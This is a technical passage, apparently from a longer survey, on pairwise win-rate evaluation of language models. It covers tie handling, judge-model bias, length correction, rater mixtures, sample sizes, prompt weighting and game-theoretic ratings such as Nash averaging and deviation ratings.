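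Discarding inconsistent verdicts has the same fault as dropping ties. Suppose a judge is consistent on 80% of model A's comparisons and favours A in 60% of those, while for model B the figures are 50% and 64%. Discarding the inconsistent verdicts gives win rates of 0.60 for A and 0.64 for B, but counting each one as half a win gives 0.58 and 0.57. B leads when they are discarded only because the judge was inconsistent on half of B's comparisons.

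Half credit can also make scores less accurate. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that scoring disagreements as ties reduced judges' accuracy by 3 to 13 percentage points on adversarial items from LLMBar, a test in which one response is clearly better. Accuracy fell because the rule turned some correct verdicts into ties. The loss is smaller for a win rate because these cases still get half credit, but the rule pulls scores towards one half.

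### Judge models

When a judge model supplies the labels, its probability $p_J$ replaces the human preference probability $p$ in the win rate formula. The error in the win rate is the average of $p_J - p$ over prompts and responses, and collecting more labels from the same judge doesn't reduce it.

Some errors leave the ranking unchanged. If a judge reverses a random rater's choice on a share $\varepsilon$ of comparisons, regardless of the responses, then $p_J = (1-2\varepsilon)p + \varepsilon$. When $\varepsilon$ is below one half, every win rate moves towards one half but the order stays the same. At $\varepsilon = 0.3$, a win rate of 60% becomes 54%.

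A judge that always chooses the majority's favourite can do more damage, because it discards the size of each majority. Suppose 55% of raters prefer one model's response to the opponent's on every prompt. Against the same opponent, 90% of raters prefer a second model's response on half the prompts and 45% do on the rest, so its win rate is 67.5%. The judge would give the first model 100% and the second 50%, reversing their order even though it identified every majority correctly.

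To estimate a win rate, a judge should instead report calibrated probabilities, meaning that raters prefer a response 70% of the time when the judge gives it a probability of 0.7. *Judging with Confidence* trained judges to do this. For Gemma 2 9B, training reduced the average gap between reported probabilities and actual frequencies from 0.118 to 0.088, raised agreement with the majority label from 78% to 87%, and raised consistency between response orders from 73% to 89%. Rescaling the untrained judge's probabilities with a single number reduced the gap to 0.083 and took much less compute.

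The labels in that test came from another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which answered as a series of invented personas. On a separate set where three human experts judged each comparison, the trained judge agreed with the experts' majority 73% of the time, compared with 66% for GPT-4.

Han and Kim measured what happens to rankings. Their five judges re-judged 4,000 comparisons among nine models, each of which already had one human vote from Chatbot Arena. The table includes Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. The last column covers 23 pairs of models with a statistically significant human preference, and counts how many of the judge's own significant conclusions favoured the same model:

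| Judge | Kappa with human votes | Kendall correlation with human ranking | Same verdict in both orders | Conclusions matching the human votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 89% | 15 of 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 88% | 17 of 19 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 83% | 22 of 23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 86% | 22 of 23 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 79% | 7 of 14 |

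Haiku and Flash-Lite often disagreed with individual voters but ranked the models almost as the voters did, as one would expect if many disagreements cancel out. Opus was the most consistent between response orders but agreed less with the voters, so consistency is a poor substitute for comparison with human labels. Luna's result may not be typical, because Han and Kim ran it with reasoning turned off.

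Other disagreements were systematic. On a scale from 0 to 1, Luna scored Anthropic's models 0.25 higher than voters did on average, Opus scored them 0.10 higher, and Haiku scored them 0.10 lower. Arena, which runs the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, reported in September 2026 that judge models choose their own responses 70% more often than people choose them. A judge can be well calibrated overall and still have such biases if it overrates some developers' models and underrates others'.

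Adding a second judge has limited benefit. Haiku and Flash-Lite each made one error in the 23 pairs, both on the same pair, so requiring them to agree did not improve their accuracy. Requiring Luna to agree with either of them removed most of Luna's errors but left only 8 pairs with a conclusion. Han and Kim report that, in Arena's analysis, the voter agreed with a unanimous verdict from twelve judges only 60.6% of the time. The disagreement may come from biases the judges share or from noise in single votes, and one vote per comparison isn't enough to separate the two.

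Human labels on a small random sample of comparisons can correct the judge's bias. The evaluator computes the judge's win rate on many comparisons, then adds the average difference between human and judge labels on the sample. The result is correct on average, however biased the judge is. With the best weighting of the judge's verdicts, the share of human labels saved is at most the square of the correlation between human and judge labels, so a correlation of 0.3 saves at most 9%. Han and Kim report a proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) that such corrections can't save more than half of the human labels when the judge is no more accurate than the models it evaluates.

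### Length and style correction

Some scores depart from the recorded preferences on purpose. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, by Yann Dubois and colleagues, estimates how often a judge would prefer a model's responses if they were as long as the opponent's. It models the judge's probability $q$ of preferring model $m$ to the baseline $b$ on prompt $x$ as

$$\log\frac{q}{1-q} = (\theta_m - \theta_b) + \phi_m \tanh\!\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x$$

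The first term is the general difference in quality. In the second, $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the two responses, $s$ is the standard deviation of the length differences, and $\phi_m$ measures how strongly length affects the verdict. The tanh function flattens out, so a very large length difference counts for little more than a large one. In the third term, $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the prompt, and the $\psi$ values let a model do relatively better or worse on hard prompts.

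The method estimates the prompt difficulties from many models together and fits the remaining terms for each model separately. It then sets the length term to zero, predicts the judge's preference on each prompt, and averages the predictions. For example, suppose a model and the baseline are equal in quality, $\phi_m$ is 0.8, and the model's response is one standard deviation longer. The fitted probability that the judge prefers the model's response is 65%, and removing the length term reduces it to 50%.

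Correcting for length breaks preference-consistency because the corrected score depends on more than the preference probability. If two models' responses each win 65% of the time against the baseline, the one that is as long as the baseline's keeps its 65%, while the one with a different length gets a different score.

Dubois and colleagues had two good reasons to accept this. Judge models may favor length more than people do, and a developer can exploit that by prompting a model to write more. In their tests, prompting the baseline model to be more concise or more verbose moved its ordinary win rate between 22.9% and 64.3%, but its corrected win rate only between 41.9% and 51.6%. The correction also raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. The improvement that Xu and colleagues found from the same correction, described in the section on opponents,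 also supports its use.

The main objection to setting the length term to zero is that a response may be longer because it contains something useful, and the correction removes the benefit of that content along with the judge's bias. If the aim is to match people's preferences, a better correction would replace the judge's length coefficient with one fitted to human votes. The method also has to extrapolate when a model's responses are nearly always longer than the baseline's, because the data then contain few comparisons at equal length.

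LMSYS (2024), the group that launched Chatbot Arena, introduced a similar correction for human votes. Its style control adjusts for answer length and the number of headers, bold passages and list items. Arena's *FAQ* explains that the Bradley-Terry model is easy to extend with such features. With the correction, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first on hard prompts and Llama 3.1 405B rose to third.

Correcting human votes for formatting needs more justification than correcting a judge model's, because voters' liking for headers or lists is itself a human preference. A corrected rating helps someone who wants to know about substance and will format the text separately. An uncorrected rating better reflects which responses voters liked, so a leaderboard should publish both.

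### Mixed populations of raters

Even unaltered human labels depend on who supplies them, because a preference probability $p$ is an average over raters. If group $g$ makes up a share $w_g$ of the raters and has preference probability $p_g$, then $p = \sum_g w_g\, p_g$, and the overall win rate is the same weighted average of the groups' win rates. An evaluator who recruited too many young raters can therefore reweight the results by age without collecting new labels, provided the raters in each age group are representative of that group.

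The logit-win rate does not have this property. Suppose two groups of equal size compare two models' responses with an opponent's response on one prompt:

| Model | First group | Second group | Overall win rate | Logit of overall probability | Average of group logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 2.09 |
| D | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.39 | 1.39 |

D leads if the evaluator combines the groups before taking the logit, but C leads if the evaluator scores each group separately and averages the scores. The order of these steps does not affect the ordinary win rate.

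Zhang and Ranganath's conditions hold the raters fixed, so they allow either function. Suppose an evaluator also required the score for a mixture of raters to be the same mixture of the groups' scores. On a single comparison, this means

$$h\big(\alpha p_1 + (1-\alpha)p_2\big) = \alpha\,h(p_1) + (1-\alpha)\,h(p_2)$$

which holds for all probabilities only if $h$ is a straight line. The ordinary win rate would then be the only score left, apart from changes of scale and zero point. This is a strong argument for the ordinary win rate if the evaluator wants each person's vote to count equally.

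Averaging over people makes the win rate a form of voting. Under the Borda count, an option gets one point each time a voter ranks it above another option. Dividing its total by the number of voters times the number of other options gives its average win rate against them. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies preferences that depend on something missing from the data, such as the rater's identity. It proves that rewards fitted to such preferences with the Bradley-Terry model rank responses by Borda count, for the same reason that ratings from balanced comparisons follow average win rates.

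They point out that this can differ sharply from ranking responses by their average value to people, and raters may gain by misreporting their preferences. For example, a rater who wants one response to win can vote against its closest rival in every comparison, even when the rival is better. As a partial remedy, they estimate a distribution of rewards for each response instead of a single number, to show where raters may disagree.

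The Borda count ignores how much each person cares. Suppose 30% of raters value response a at 1 and response b at 0, while the other 70% value a at 0 and b at 0.1. The average values are 0.30 for a and 0.07 for b. Suppose also that each rater follows a Bradley-Terry model, choosing b over a with probability $\sigma(10(u_b - u_a))$, where $u_a$ and $u_b$ are the rater's values for a and b. Then the first group almost never chooses b, and the second chooses it 73% of the time. Overall, b wins 51% of comparisons, although a's average value is more than four times as high.

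In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) worked out how bad this can get. In their model, each rater has a value between 0 and 1 for every response, and a number $\lambda$ (10 in the example) sets how reliably raters choose the response they value more. The distortion of a training method is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average value to the average value of the model it produces. For large $\lambda$, they proved that no method based on comparisons can guarantee a distortion below about $\lambda/2$. Nash learning from human feedback achieves this bound. For RLHF and DPO, the distortion is at least about $\lambda$ even without a KL penalty. With a penalty, it can grow exponentially with $\lambda$ or be unbounded, depending on how responses are paired in the data.

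Without a KL penalty, RLHF on balanced comparisons chooses the response with the highest Borda count. The weaker guarantee therefore also applies to choosing a response by its average win rate against a pool. This is a reason to prefer the worst-case win rate from the section on opponents, even though that score is not prevalence-consistent. These guarantees describe worst cases, however, and assume that one person's values are comparable with another's. An evaluator who needs to know how much people care should ask them directly, because more yes-or-no labels can't fully recover the strength of their preferences.

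### How many labels separate two models

Once the evaluator has settled on the raters and the treatment of ties, sampling noise still limits what the labels can show. If one model wins a share $1/2 + \delta$ of decisive comparisons with another, a test at the 5% level has a 90% chance of detecting the difference when the number of labels is about

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 1.28)^2}{4\delta^2} \approx \frac{2.63}{\delta^2}$$

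Lee recommends this formula for planning human evaluations. Halving the difference multiplies the number of labels by four:

| Win rate in direct comparisons | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | 263 |
| 56% | 731 |
| 55% | about 1,050 |
| 52% | about 6,600 |
| 51% | about 26,300 |

Close comparisons are common. Six of the 34 Chatbot Arena pairs in Lee's data had win rates within 10 percentage points of 50%. A typical pair among those six would need about 500 labels. On BigCodeArena, where people compare programs after running them, 27 of 66 pairs were that close.

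Lee suggests estimating the difference from a pilot with 30 to 100 labels, and gives the example of a model that wins 56% of 50 comparisons. But that estimate has a standard error of 7 percentage points. If the true win rate is 63%, about 156 labels are enough, and if it is 50%, there is no difference to detect. It is safer to decide in advance on the smallest difference that would matter and collect enough labels to detect it.

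Giving half credit for ties doesn't make a difference between models harder to detect. If Model A wins 30% of comparisons, loses 10% and ties 60%, detecting the difference takes 42 decisive labels, or about 105 comparisons. Half credit also takes about 105 when the variance is calculated correctly. The formula above gives 263 because half credit reduces the margin over one half from 0.25 to 0.10, and the formula assumes that ties are as noisy as wins and losses. Lee's finding that half credit requires about 60% more judgments for some close pairs results from the same assumption.

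Comparing two models through a common opponent takes more labels than comparing them directly. To detect a difference of 5 percentage points between two win rates near one half, an evaluator needs about 2,100 independent labels for each model, or 4,200 in total. A direct comparison in which one model wins 55% of the time takes about 1,050.

For an ordinary win rate, new prompts are more useful than repeated labels. If $n$ labels are spread over comparisons with $k$ labels each, the variance of the estimated win rate is

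$$\frac{k\,\mathrm{Var}(p) + \mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}{n}$$

where $p$ is the preference probability, which varies between comparisons. The variance is lowest when $k$ is 1. Repeated labels are worth their cost mainly when the evaluator wants to estimate individual preference probabilities, for example to apply a logarithm or to check a judge's calibration.

When there are too few preference labels to separate two models, the evaluator should report that instead of calling the models equal. Arena now gives each model a rank spread, which runs from the best to the worst rank compatible with all the models' confidence intervals. Two models with overlapping spreads may still differ in quality, but there are not yet enough votes to establish which one voters prefer.

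## How much each prompt counts

Suppose a model beats another in 40% of comparisons on chat prompts and 70% on coding prompts. If 80% of the prompts are chat and the rest are coding, its overall win rate is 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 70%, or 46%. If half are chat, the win rate is 55%. The model wins more than half of all comparisons whenever coding makes up more than a third of the prompts. More labels would make the 40% and 70% estimates more precise, but they wouldn't show what the mix of prompts should be.

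### Which prompts the score should reflect

A hospital that wants an assistant for its staff may start from a public dataset that consists mostly of chat and code. Its staff will mostly ask for help with letters and appointment notes. The hospital may care most about questions on drug doses, which are rare but dangerous to get wrong. The dataset, the staff's requests and the hospital's priorities are three different prompt distributions, and a model can have a different win rate on each.

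Zhang and Ranganath require the score to follow a prompt distribution, but they let the evaluator choose which one. A win rate on the dataset's own mix of prompts can therefore meet both conditions and still not answer the hospital's question.

If the data contain every kind of prompt that matters, the evaluator can correct the mix without new labels. Let $q(x)$ be the frequency of prompt $x$ in the data, $p(x)$ the frequency it should have, and $w(x)$ the model's win rate on it. Multiplying and dividing the win rate formula by $q(x)$ gives

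$$\sum_x p(x)\,w(x) = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,w(x)$$

so each comparison gets the weight $p(x)/q(x)$. This is importance weighting, which the section on stored pairs applied to responses. In the example, moving from an 80/20 mix to equal shares gives each chat comparison a weight of 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, and each coding comparison a weight of 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. The weighted average is 0.55, as before.

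Reweighting makes the estimate somewhat less precise. With 800 chat comparisons and 200 coding comparisons, the reweighted win rate has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. With 500 of each, the standard error would have been 1.5 points.

Reweighting also can't correct for a kind of prompt that is missing from the data, because $q(x)$ is zero there. Suppose the target is 50% chat, 40% coding and 10% medical questions, but the data contain no medical questions. If chat and coding contribute 0.48 to the win rate, the total could be anywhere from 0.48 to 0.58, so we can't tell whether the model beats its opponent.

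Evaluators usually know only what share of the target prompts falls in each category, so they give all prompts in a category the same weight. This assumes that the coding prompts in the data resemble the ones users will send. The 70% win rate on coding might be an average of 90% on short scripts and 50% on debugging, with equal numbers of each. If three quarters of users' coding requests are about debugging, the model's win rate on coding falls to 60%. With equal shares of chat and coding, its overall win rate is then 0.50 instead of 0.55.

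### How arenas and benchmarks set the weights

Removing duplicate prompts from a dataset can change the weights too. Suppose 200 of 1,000 prompts are the same greeting, and a model wins 30% of comparisons on the greeting and 55% on the other 800 prompts, which are all distinct. Its overall win rate is 50%, but it rises to 55% if the evaluator deletes all but one greeting. The higher figure suits an evaluator who wants to know how the model handles varied requests, but it overstates the win rate if users open with a greeting one time in five. Deleting exact duplicates also leaves slightly reworded greetings in the data, each with full weight.

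Arena publishes separate boards, which lets readers choose part of the weighting. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) reports that the text board has more than 5 million votes, while the code and search boards have around 100,000. A language model also labels prompts for traits such as creativity, mathematics and domain knowledge. One prompt can have several traits, so a reader who averages scores across traits will count some prompts more than once.

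Some benchmarks use prompts chosen for how well they distinguish models. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) describes BenchBuilder, a pipeline that selects prompts from crowdsourced data by seven qualities, and Arena-Hard-Auto, the benchmark it produced. The paper assesses the benchmark by its separability, roughly how clearly it distinguishes models. In *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), Liu, Gemp and colleagues describe separability as the criterion for selecting the prompts as well. They define a prompt's separability as the average absolute difference between two models' results on it, across all pairs of models.

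Dropping prompts on which every model wins half the time would save money without changing any ranking. But dropping prompts on which models differ only slightly can change the ranking if those prompts are common. Suppose model A beats model B in 52% of comparisons on everyday prompts and 35% on hard ones, and everyday prompts make up 90% of use. A wins 50.3% of comparisons overall, but a benchmark of only hard prompts would rank B first. By the formula in the previous section, an evaluator needs about 120 labels to detect B's lead on the hard prompts and about 290,000 to detect A's overall lead.

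In 2024, rankings from Arena-Hard-Auto's hard prompts agreed 98.6% with Chatbot Arena's rankings, at a cost of \$20 per model. Hard prompts were therefore a good substitute for the Arena's mix of prompts when ranking the models of that time. The agreement could weaken if developers improve their models mainly on hard prompts.

*Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025) trains a language model that takes a prompt and returns a Bradley-Terry rating for every model on that prompt, so it doesn't need fixed categories. Users can combine the ratings over their own past prompts to get a personal leaderboard, or send each new prompt to the model with the best predicted rating. As with category ratings, users have to convert the rating differences to win probabilities before averaging them. If a model leads a rival by 4 on one prompt and trails by 1 on three others, its average rating is 0.25 higher, but its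 predicted win rate is 45%.

This approach is hard to verify because few prompts have enough votes to check their ratings individually. Its predictions rely on what the trained model has learned from similar prompts, so they may be poor for users whose prompts are unlike the Arena's. *Capturing LLM Capabilities via Evidence-Calibrated Query Clustering* (2026) measures a ranking's quality for a given query by how well the ranking explains that query's recorded comparisons. Evaluators could run the same check on a sample of their own prompts before trusting a personal leaderboard.

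### Nash averaging

All of these methods need someone to choose the weights. In *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) proposed deriving the weights from a game instead. They worried that benchmark suites had grown so large that easy or repetitive tasks could distort an average. Their method, Nash averaging, is meant to adjust to such redundancy automatically, so that evaluators can include every task they have.

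When the method compares models on prompts, one player chooses a model and the other chooses a prompt. The model player wants a high win rate and the prompt player wants a low one. Each can choose at random with any probabilities. A model's rating is its average win rate under the prompt player's probabilities $s(x)$ at the Nash equilibrium, where neither player gains by switching:

$$r(m) = \sum_x s(x)\,w(m, x)$$

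The following example treats chat and coding as single prompts. Model 1 is the model from the start of this section:

| Model | Chat | Coding | Win rate at 80/20 | Win rate at 50/50 | Nash average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.37 |

The prompt player chooses the chat prompt two thirds of the time, which makes models 1 and 2 equally good. The model player chooses each of these models half the time, which makes the two prompts equally hard. Model 3 is worse than model 1 on both prompts, so the model player never chooses it. Adding nine copies of the chat prompt changes nothing, because the ten copies are together still chosen two thirds of the time.

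A game can have several equilibria, and Nash averaging uses the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one with the most evenly spread probabilities. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) proves that every two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss has exactly one such equilibrium.

Under this rule, copied prompts can affect scores again when there are several equilibria. Suppose there are two prompts, and the best model wins half the time on each while every other model does worse on both. The prompt player then has no reason to prefer either prompt, so the rule gives them equal probability. If someone copies one prompt, the rule gives each of the three entries a third, so the copied prompt gets two thirds in total. The score of a model that wins 40% on that prompt and 20% on the other rises from 0.30 to 0.33. Exact ties like this are rare in measured data,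 but they show that choosing an equilibrium by entropy can favor copied prompts.

A more practical problem is that the prompt player seeks the hardest prompts. If the example also had a prompt on which every model wins 10% of the time, the prompt player would always choose it and all three models would be rated 0.10, even though that prompt doesn't show which model is better. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu et al., 2025) calls this kind of evaluation unsatisfying for the same reason.

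### A game with two models and a prompt

Liu and colleagues changed the prompt player's goal. In their game, the prompt player is rewarded for finding prompts that separate models, whether or not the prompts are hard. There are three players, who choose at the same time:

- The prompt player chooses a prompt.
- The king chooses a model.
- The rebel chooses a model to compete with the king's.

A judge compares the two models' responses to the prompt and gives a score between −1 and 1, where 1 is the best result for the king. The king's payoff is this score, and the rebel's is its negative. The prompt player receives the score's absolute value, so its payoff is high when either model wins clearly and zero when they tie. If the king and the rebel choose the same model, the rebel receives −1. This penalty keeps them from both settling on one model, which would leave the prompt player with no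 difference to find.

Liu and colleagues find an equilibrium of this game and rate model $m$ by how much the king's payoff would change if the king always chose $m$:

$$r(m) = u_k(m, x_{-k}) - u_k(x)$$

Here $u_k$ is the king's average payoff, $x$ is the equilibrium and $x_{-k}$ is the other two players' part of it. This quantity is called regret. It can't be positive, because the king would then have a reason to switch. Models that the king uses at equilibrium are rated zero, and the rest are rated zero or lower. Several models can therefore tie for first place.

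Prompts get ratings in the same way, according to how well they separate the models that the king and rebel choose. Two copies of a prompt get the same rating but split the probability a single copy would have, so together they have no more influence than one would.

The main technical difficulty is choosing an equilibrium, because a game of this kind can have many, and they can rank the models differently. The game that Liu and colleagues built from real prompts had 80 equilibria without randomness, and a search found 128 more with randomness, each with its own ratings.

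Ordinary entropy is a poor guide here because duplicating an option can change which equilibrium has the highest entropy. Liu and colleagues use the game of chicken as an example. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. If both swerve they get 0, if both go straight they get −12, and if only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. In one equilibrium, each driver swerves with probability 11/12. In the other two, one driver always swerves and the other always goes straight. The first has an entropy of 0.83 bits and the others have none, so the highest-entropy rule selects the first. If each driver is given a second, identical way of going straight, the entropy of the first equilibrium rises to 0.99 bits, but that of the other two rises to 1 bit, so the rule selects one of them instead.

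Their solution is a measure that they call affinity entropy, which counts strategies with the same payoffs as one. For exact copies, and with the settings in their experiments, it equals

$$1 - \sum_c m_c^2$$

where $m_c$ is the total probability of all the copies of strategy $c$. It is highest when each distinct strategy has the same total probability, however many copies there are. The procedure starts from that point, with players who choose almost at random, and follows the equilibrium as their choices become less random. Liu and colleagues checked the result against the other 127 equilibria with randomness. It was the least risky, in the sense that players lost least by following it when the others might be following a different equilibrium.

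### The simulation and the test on real prompts

Liu and colleagues argue that Elo ratings encourage developers to specialize in whatever the prompts emphasize. They tested this in a simulation where each prompt is a mixture of skills and each model has a level in every skill. A model's advantage over another on a prompt is the sum of its leads in each skill, weighted by how much the prompt uses that skill. At every step, the simulation adds a new model that ranks first under the current rating method. In one version, it also adds one of 64 random candidate prompts, the one with the highest separability in the Elo runs or the highest equilibrium rating in the equilibrium runs.

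Over 32 trials, the models and prompts covered the skills less and less evenly under Elo ratings, and adding prompts narrowed the coverage further. Coverage stayed broad under equilibrium ratings.

If the average prompt is 40% coding, 35% writing and 25% mathematics, a unit of improvement in coding raises a model's average result by 0.40, more than a unit in either other skill. Developers therefore improve their models' coding, which widens the differences between models in that skill. Coding prompts then separate the models best, so the selection rule adds more of them. Under equilibrium ratings, the prompt weights and the most rewarding skill both shift as models improve.

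The simulation shows that this feedback is possible, but it assumes that a unit of improvement in a skill is always worth the same. Under a Bradley-Terry model, extending a large lead adds less and less to the win rate. Suppose coding has a weight of 0.6 and writing 0.4, and a developer leads its rival by 2 in coding but is level in writing. A small improvement in coding raises the overall win rate by about 0.06 per unit, compared with 0.10 for writing, so the developer gains more by improving its writing. Raman and colleagues model developers' incentives this way. Contrary to the narrowing that the simulation predicts, they found in LM Arena data that developers improved more in categories where they lagged behind competitors, alongside the persistent strengths described earlier.

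Specialization isn't necessarily bad either. If 40% of what users ask for really is coding, a developer who concentrates on it serves them. The simulation counts this as a loss because its measure weights all skills equally.

For the test on real prompts, Liu and colleagues used the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard v0.1 and responses from 17 models. The judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, compared every pair of models on every prompt eight times, four times in each order, for a total of about 544,000 judgments. The equilibrium ranking was close to the Elo ranking, with a few models one or two places higher or lower.

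They then added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro, the top model, did badly. After 250 copies, its Elo rank had fallen considerably, but it stayed first under the equilibrium ratings even after 500. With near copies, whose payoffs differed slightly from those of the originals, the equilibrium rankings changed only gradually, even after 1,000 additions.

The stability with exact copies follows from the mathematics, so the test mainly confirms that the computation works. The test provides little evidence about which model is best, because the winning model was also the judge. Liu and colleagues warn that judge models may prefer their own responses and that the paper's results are not an objective assessment.

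They also report that a small share of the prompts largely determines the equilibrium ratings, so errors on those prompts matter more. For example, if an equilibrium gave equal weight to 20 of the 500 prompts and no weight to the rest, random errors in the verdicts would affect a model's average about five times as much as if all 500 counted equally.

### Deviation ratings

Marris and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, avoid having to select a single equilibrium. They use coarse correlated equilibria, in which an imaginary coordinator draws a combination of choices for all the players. The players may not gain on average by ignoring the coordinator and committing in advance to one fixed choice. If $\sigma(a)$ is the probability of combination $a$ and $G_p$ is player $p$'s payoff, the gain from committing to choice $a'$ is

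$$\delta_p(a') = \sum_a \sigma(a)\,\big[G_p(a', a_{-p}) - G_p(a)\big]$$

where $a_{-p}$ is what the other players do. A choice's deviation rating is this gain for a particular kind of equilibrium, which the following procedure finds:

1. Find the probabilities that make the largest gain, over all players and choices, as small as possible.
2. Fix the ratings of the choices that have this largest gain.
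3. Repeat for the remaining choices until every choice has a rating.

Each step is a linear program, a type of optimization problem that standard software solves efficiently. Copying a prompt only repeats an existing constraint, so the achievable gains and the ratings don't change. More than one set of probabilities may satisfy the procedure, but they all lead to the same ratings.

Marris and colleagues couldn't apply this to Chatbot Arena because each prompt there has results for only two models. They instead used LiveBench, which scores models on 18 tasks. They set the payoff between two models on a task to the difference in their scores, and rewarded the task player for large differences in either direction.

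Elo ratings and simple averages gave nearly the same result. Under the deviation ratings, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and Gemini 1.5 Pro tied for first place. Each had a different strength, such as code generation for Claude and summarizing for Gemini. Marris and colleagues consider the tie appropriate, since ranking models with different strengths requires further assumptions. The tie is a fair summary for a reader with no particular use in mind, but a company that wants a coding assistant could use the task scores to choose between the models.

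### Clone invariance and prevalence-consistency

Marris and colleagues define clone invariance to mean that an added copy of a prompt or model gets the same rating as the original and changes no other rating. No score can have this property and also meet Zhang and Ranganath's conditions if the prompt distribution comes from counting the prompts in the data.

To prove this, take a model that always wins on one prompt and never wins on another. By preference-consistency, its scores on the separate prompts are $h(1)$ and $h(0)$, with $h(1)$ greater than $h(0)$. If each prompt occurs once, prevalence-consistency requires the score

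$$\tfrac{1}{2}h(1) + \tfrac{1}{2}h(0)$$

Now copy the first prompt. It makes up two thirds of the data, so the score must become

$$\tfrac{2}{3}h(1) + \tfrac{1}{3}h(0)$$

The difference is $\tfrac{1}{6}\big(h(1) - h(0)\big)$, which is positive. Clone invariance requires it to be zero, so no score can meet both requirements. The ordinary win rate, for example, rises from 0.50 to 0.67.

The proof needs $h$ to be finite at 0 and 1, which excludes the logarithm and the logit. Replacing "always" and "never" with 90% and 10% extends the proof to both. The same argument works for a copied opponent if the opponent's distribution comes from counting the models in a pool.

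The conflict arises only when the prompt weights come from counting how often each prompt appears. An evaluator can instead fix the weights in advance, for example at half for each of the two prompts, and let copies share their prompt's weight. Copying a prompt then changes neither the prompt distribution nor the ordinary win rate. The conflict is therefore about whether the number of times a prompt appears is evidence of how much it should count.

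Equilibrium ratings don't avoid the conflict this way, because they don't depend on the evaluator's weights or the counts. In the table above, models 1 and 2 tie under Nash averaging for any mix of chat and coding. If coding were 1% of use, they would still tie, even though model 1 would win 40% of comparisons and model 2 would win 60%.

### Whether frequency should matter

The best argument for counting repeated prompts is that people repeat them. If a thousand users ask for help with a cover letter, a model that writes better cover letters helps a thousand people. Counting those requests once would give them no more weight than a question that one person asked once. Liu and colleagues acknowledge a version of this point. They compare prompts to votes, and note that ignoring repeated votes goes against the spirit of voting theory, which has a long-standing principle that copies of a candidate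 shouldn't affect an election. They still argue that open-ended evaluation needs protection from copies of both candidates and prompts.

Their reason is that prompt counts on a public site may not reflect anyone's needs. Marris and colleagues point out that visitors to Chatbot Arena may not represent the people who use language models elsewhere, and that anyone can submit any prompt as often as they like. A hundred copies of a puzzle could come from a hundred curious people, one enthusiast, or someone with an interest in the result, such as one of the developers who spend heavily to climb these leaderboards. Analysts often can't tell from the data which of these happened.

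Clone invariance is only a partial answer to this. It stops exact copies of a prompt from changing the ratings, but a new prompt can still change them, as happened with the prompt on which every model won 10% of the time. Reworded prompts count as new unless their payoffs are identical. No one chooses the weights in an equilibrium rating, but they still favour users whose prompts separate the strongest models.

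Evaluators should use the counts of each kind of prompt when they can trust them. A company with logs of its own users' requests knows how often each kind occurs, and it can give each user the same total weight to limit any one user's influence. On a public arena, the counts are much weaker evidence, so stated weights for each kind of prompt are easier to defend. Equilibrium ratings are more useful there for finding prompts that separate strong models than for deciding how much those prompts should count.

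### Reducing the influence of repeated prompts

Some methods aim for a middle course, in which repeated prompts count for something but not in full. Fleisig and colleagues propose a density-smoothed version of the Bradley-Terry model. In the standard version, each model has a strength $e^{\theta_m}$ and the chance of winning depends only on the two strengths. In the smoothed version, each prompt and response together form an item $x$, with the score

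$$\tilde{s}(x) = \sum_z e^{\theta_{m(z)}}\, K(x, z)$$

The sum covers every item $z$ in the data, including repeats. Here $m(z)$ is the model that produced $z$, and $K(x, z)$ measures how similar $x$ and $z$ are. The predicted chance that one response beats another is its share of their combined scores. Fleisig and colleagues expect repeating a comparison to have diminishing returns under this method, because each repeat also raises the scores of similar items, including the losing response. They present the method as a theoretical contribution and report no test of it.

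A small example suggests that the method may not work as intended. Suppose model A always wins on one prompt and model B always wins on another, with 50 comparisons on each, so their ratings are equal. Adding 50 copies of the comparison that A wins puts A ahead by 120 Elo points in a standard fit. Smoothing increases this lead to 150 points if the similarity is 1 between identical items, 0.1 between the two responses to the same prompt, and 0 between items from different prompts. The lead grows because the smoothed scores of the two responses are closer together than the models' strengths, so the fit needs a larger rating difference to match the same results. If the similarity between the competing responses is also 0, the lead is 120 points again.

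In this example, smoothing never reduces the effect of the copies. Fleisig and colleagues also penalize large ratings, which can shrink the lead, but the penalty would also shrink the effect of genuine evidence. The outcome could be different with many models and overlapping topics, so the method needs testing on real votes before a leaderboard adopts it.

Their simpler suggestion is to sort the prompts into groups and give each group the same weight. Copies then affect only their own group's average. In the example at the start of this section, equal weights for chat and coding give a win rate of 0.55 however many chat prompts there are. An evaluator who wants the counts to matter somewhat could weight each group by the square root of its size. An 80/20 mix then gets weights of two thirds and one third, and the win rate is 0.50.

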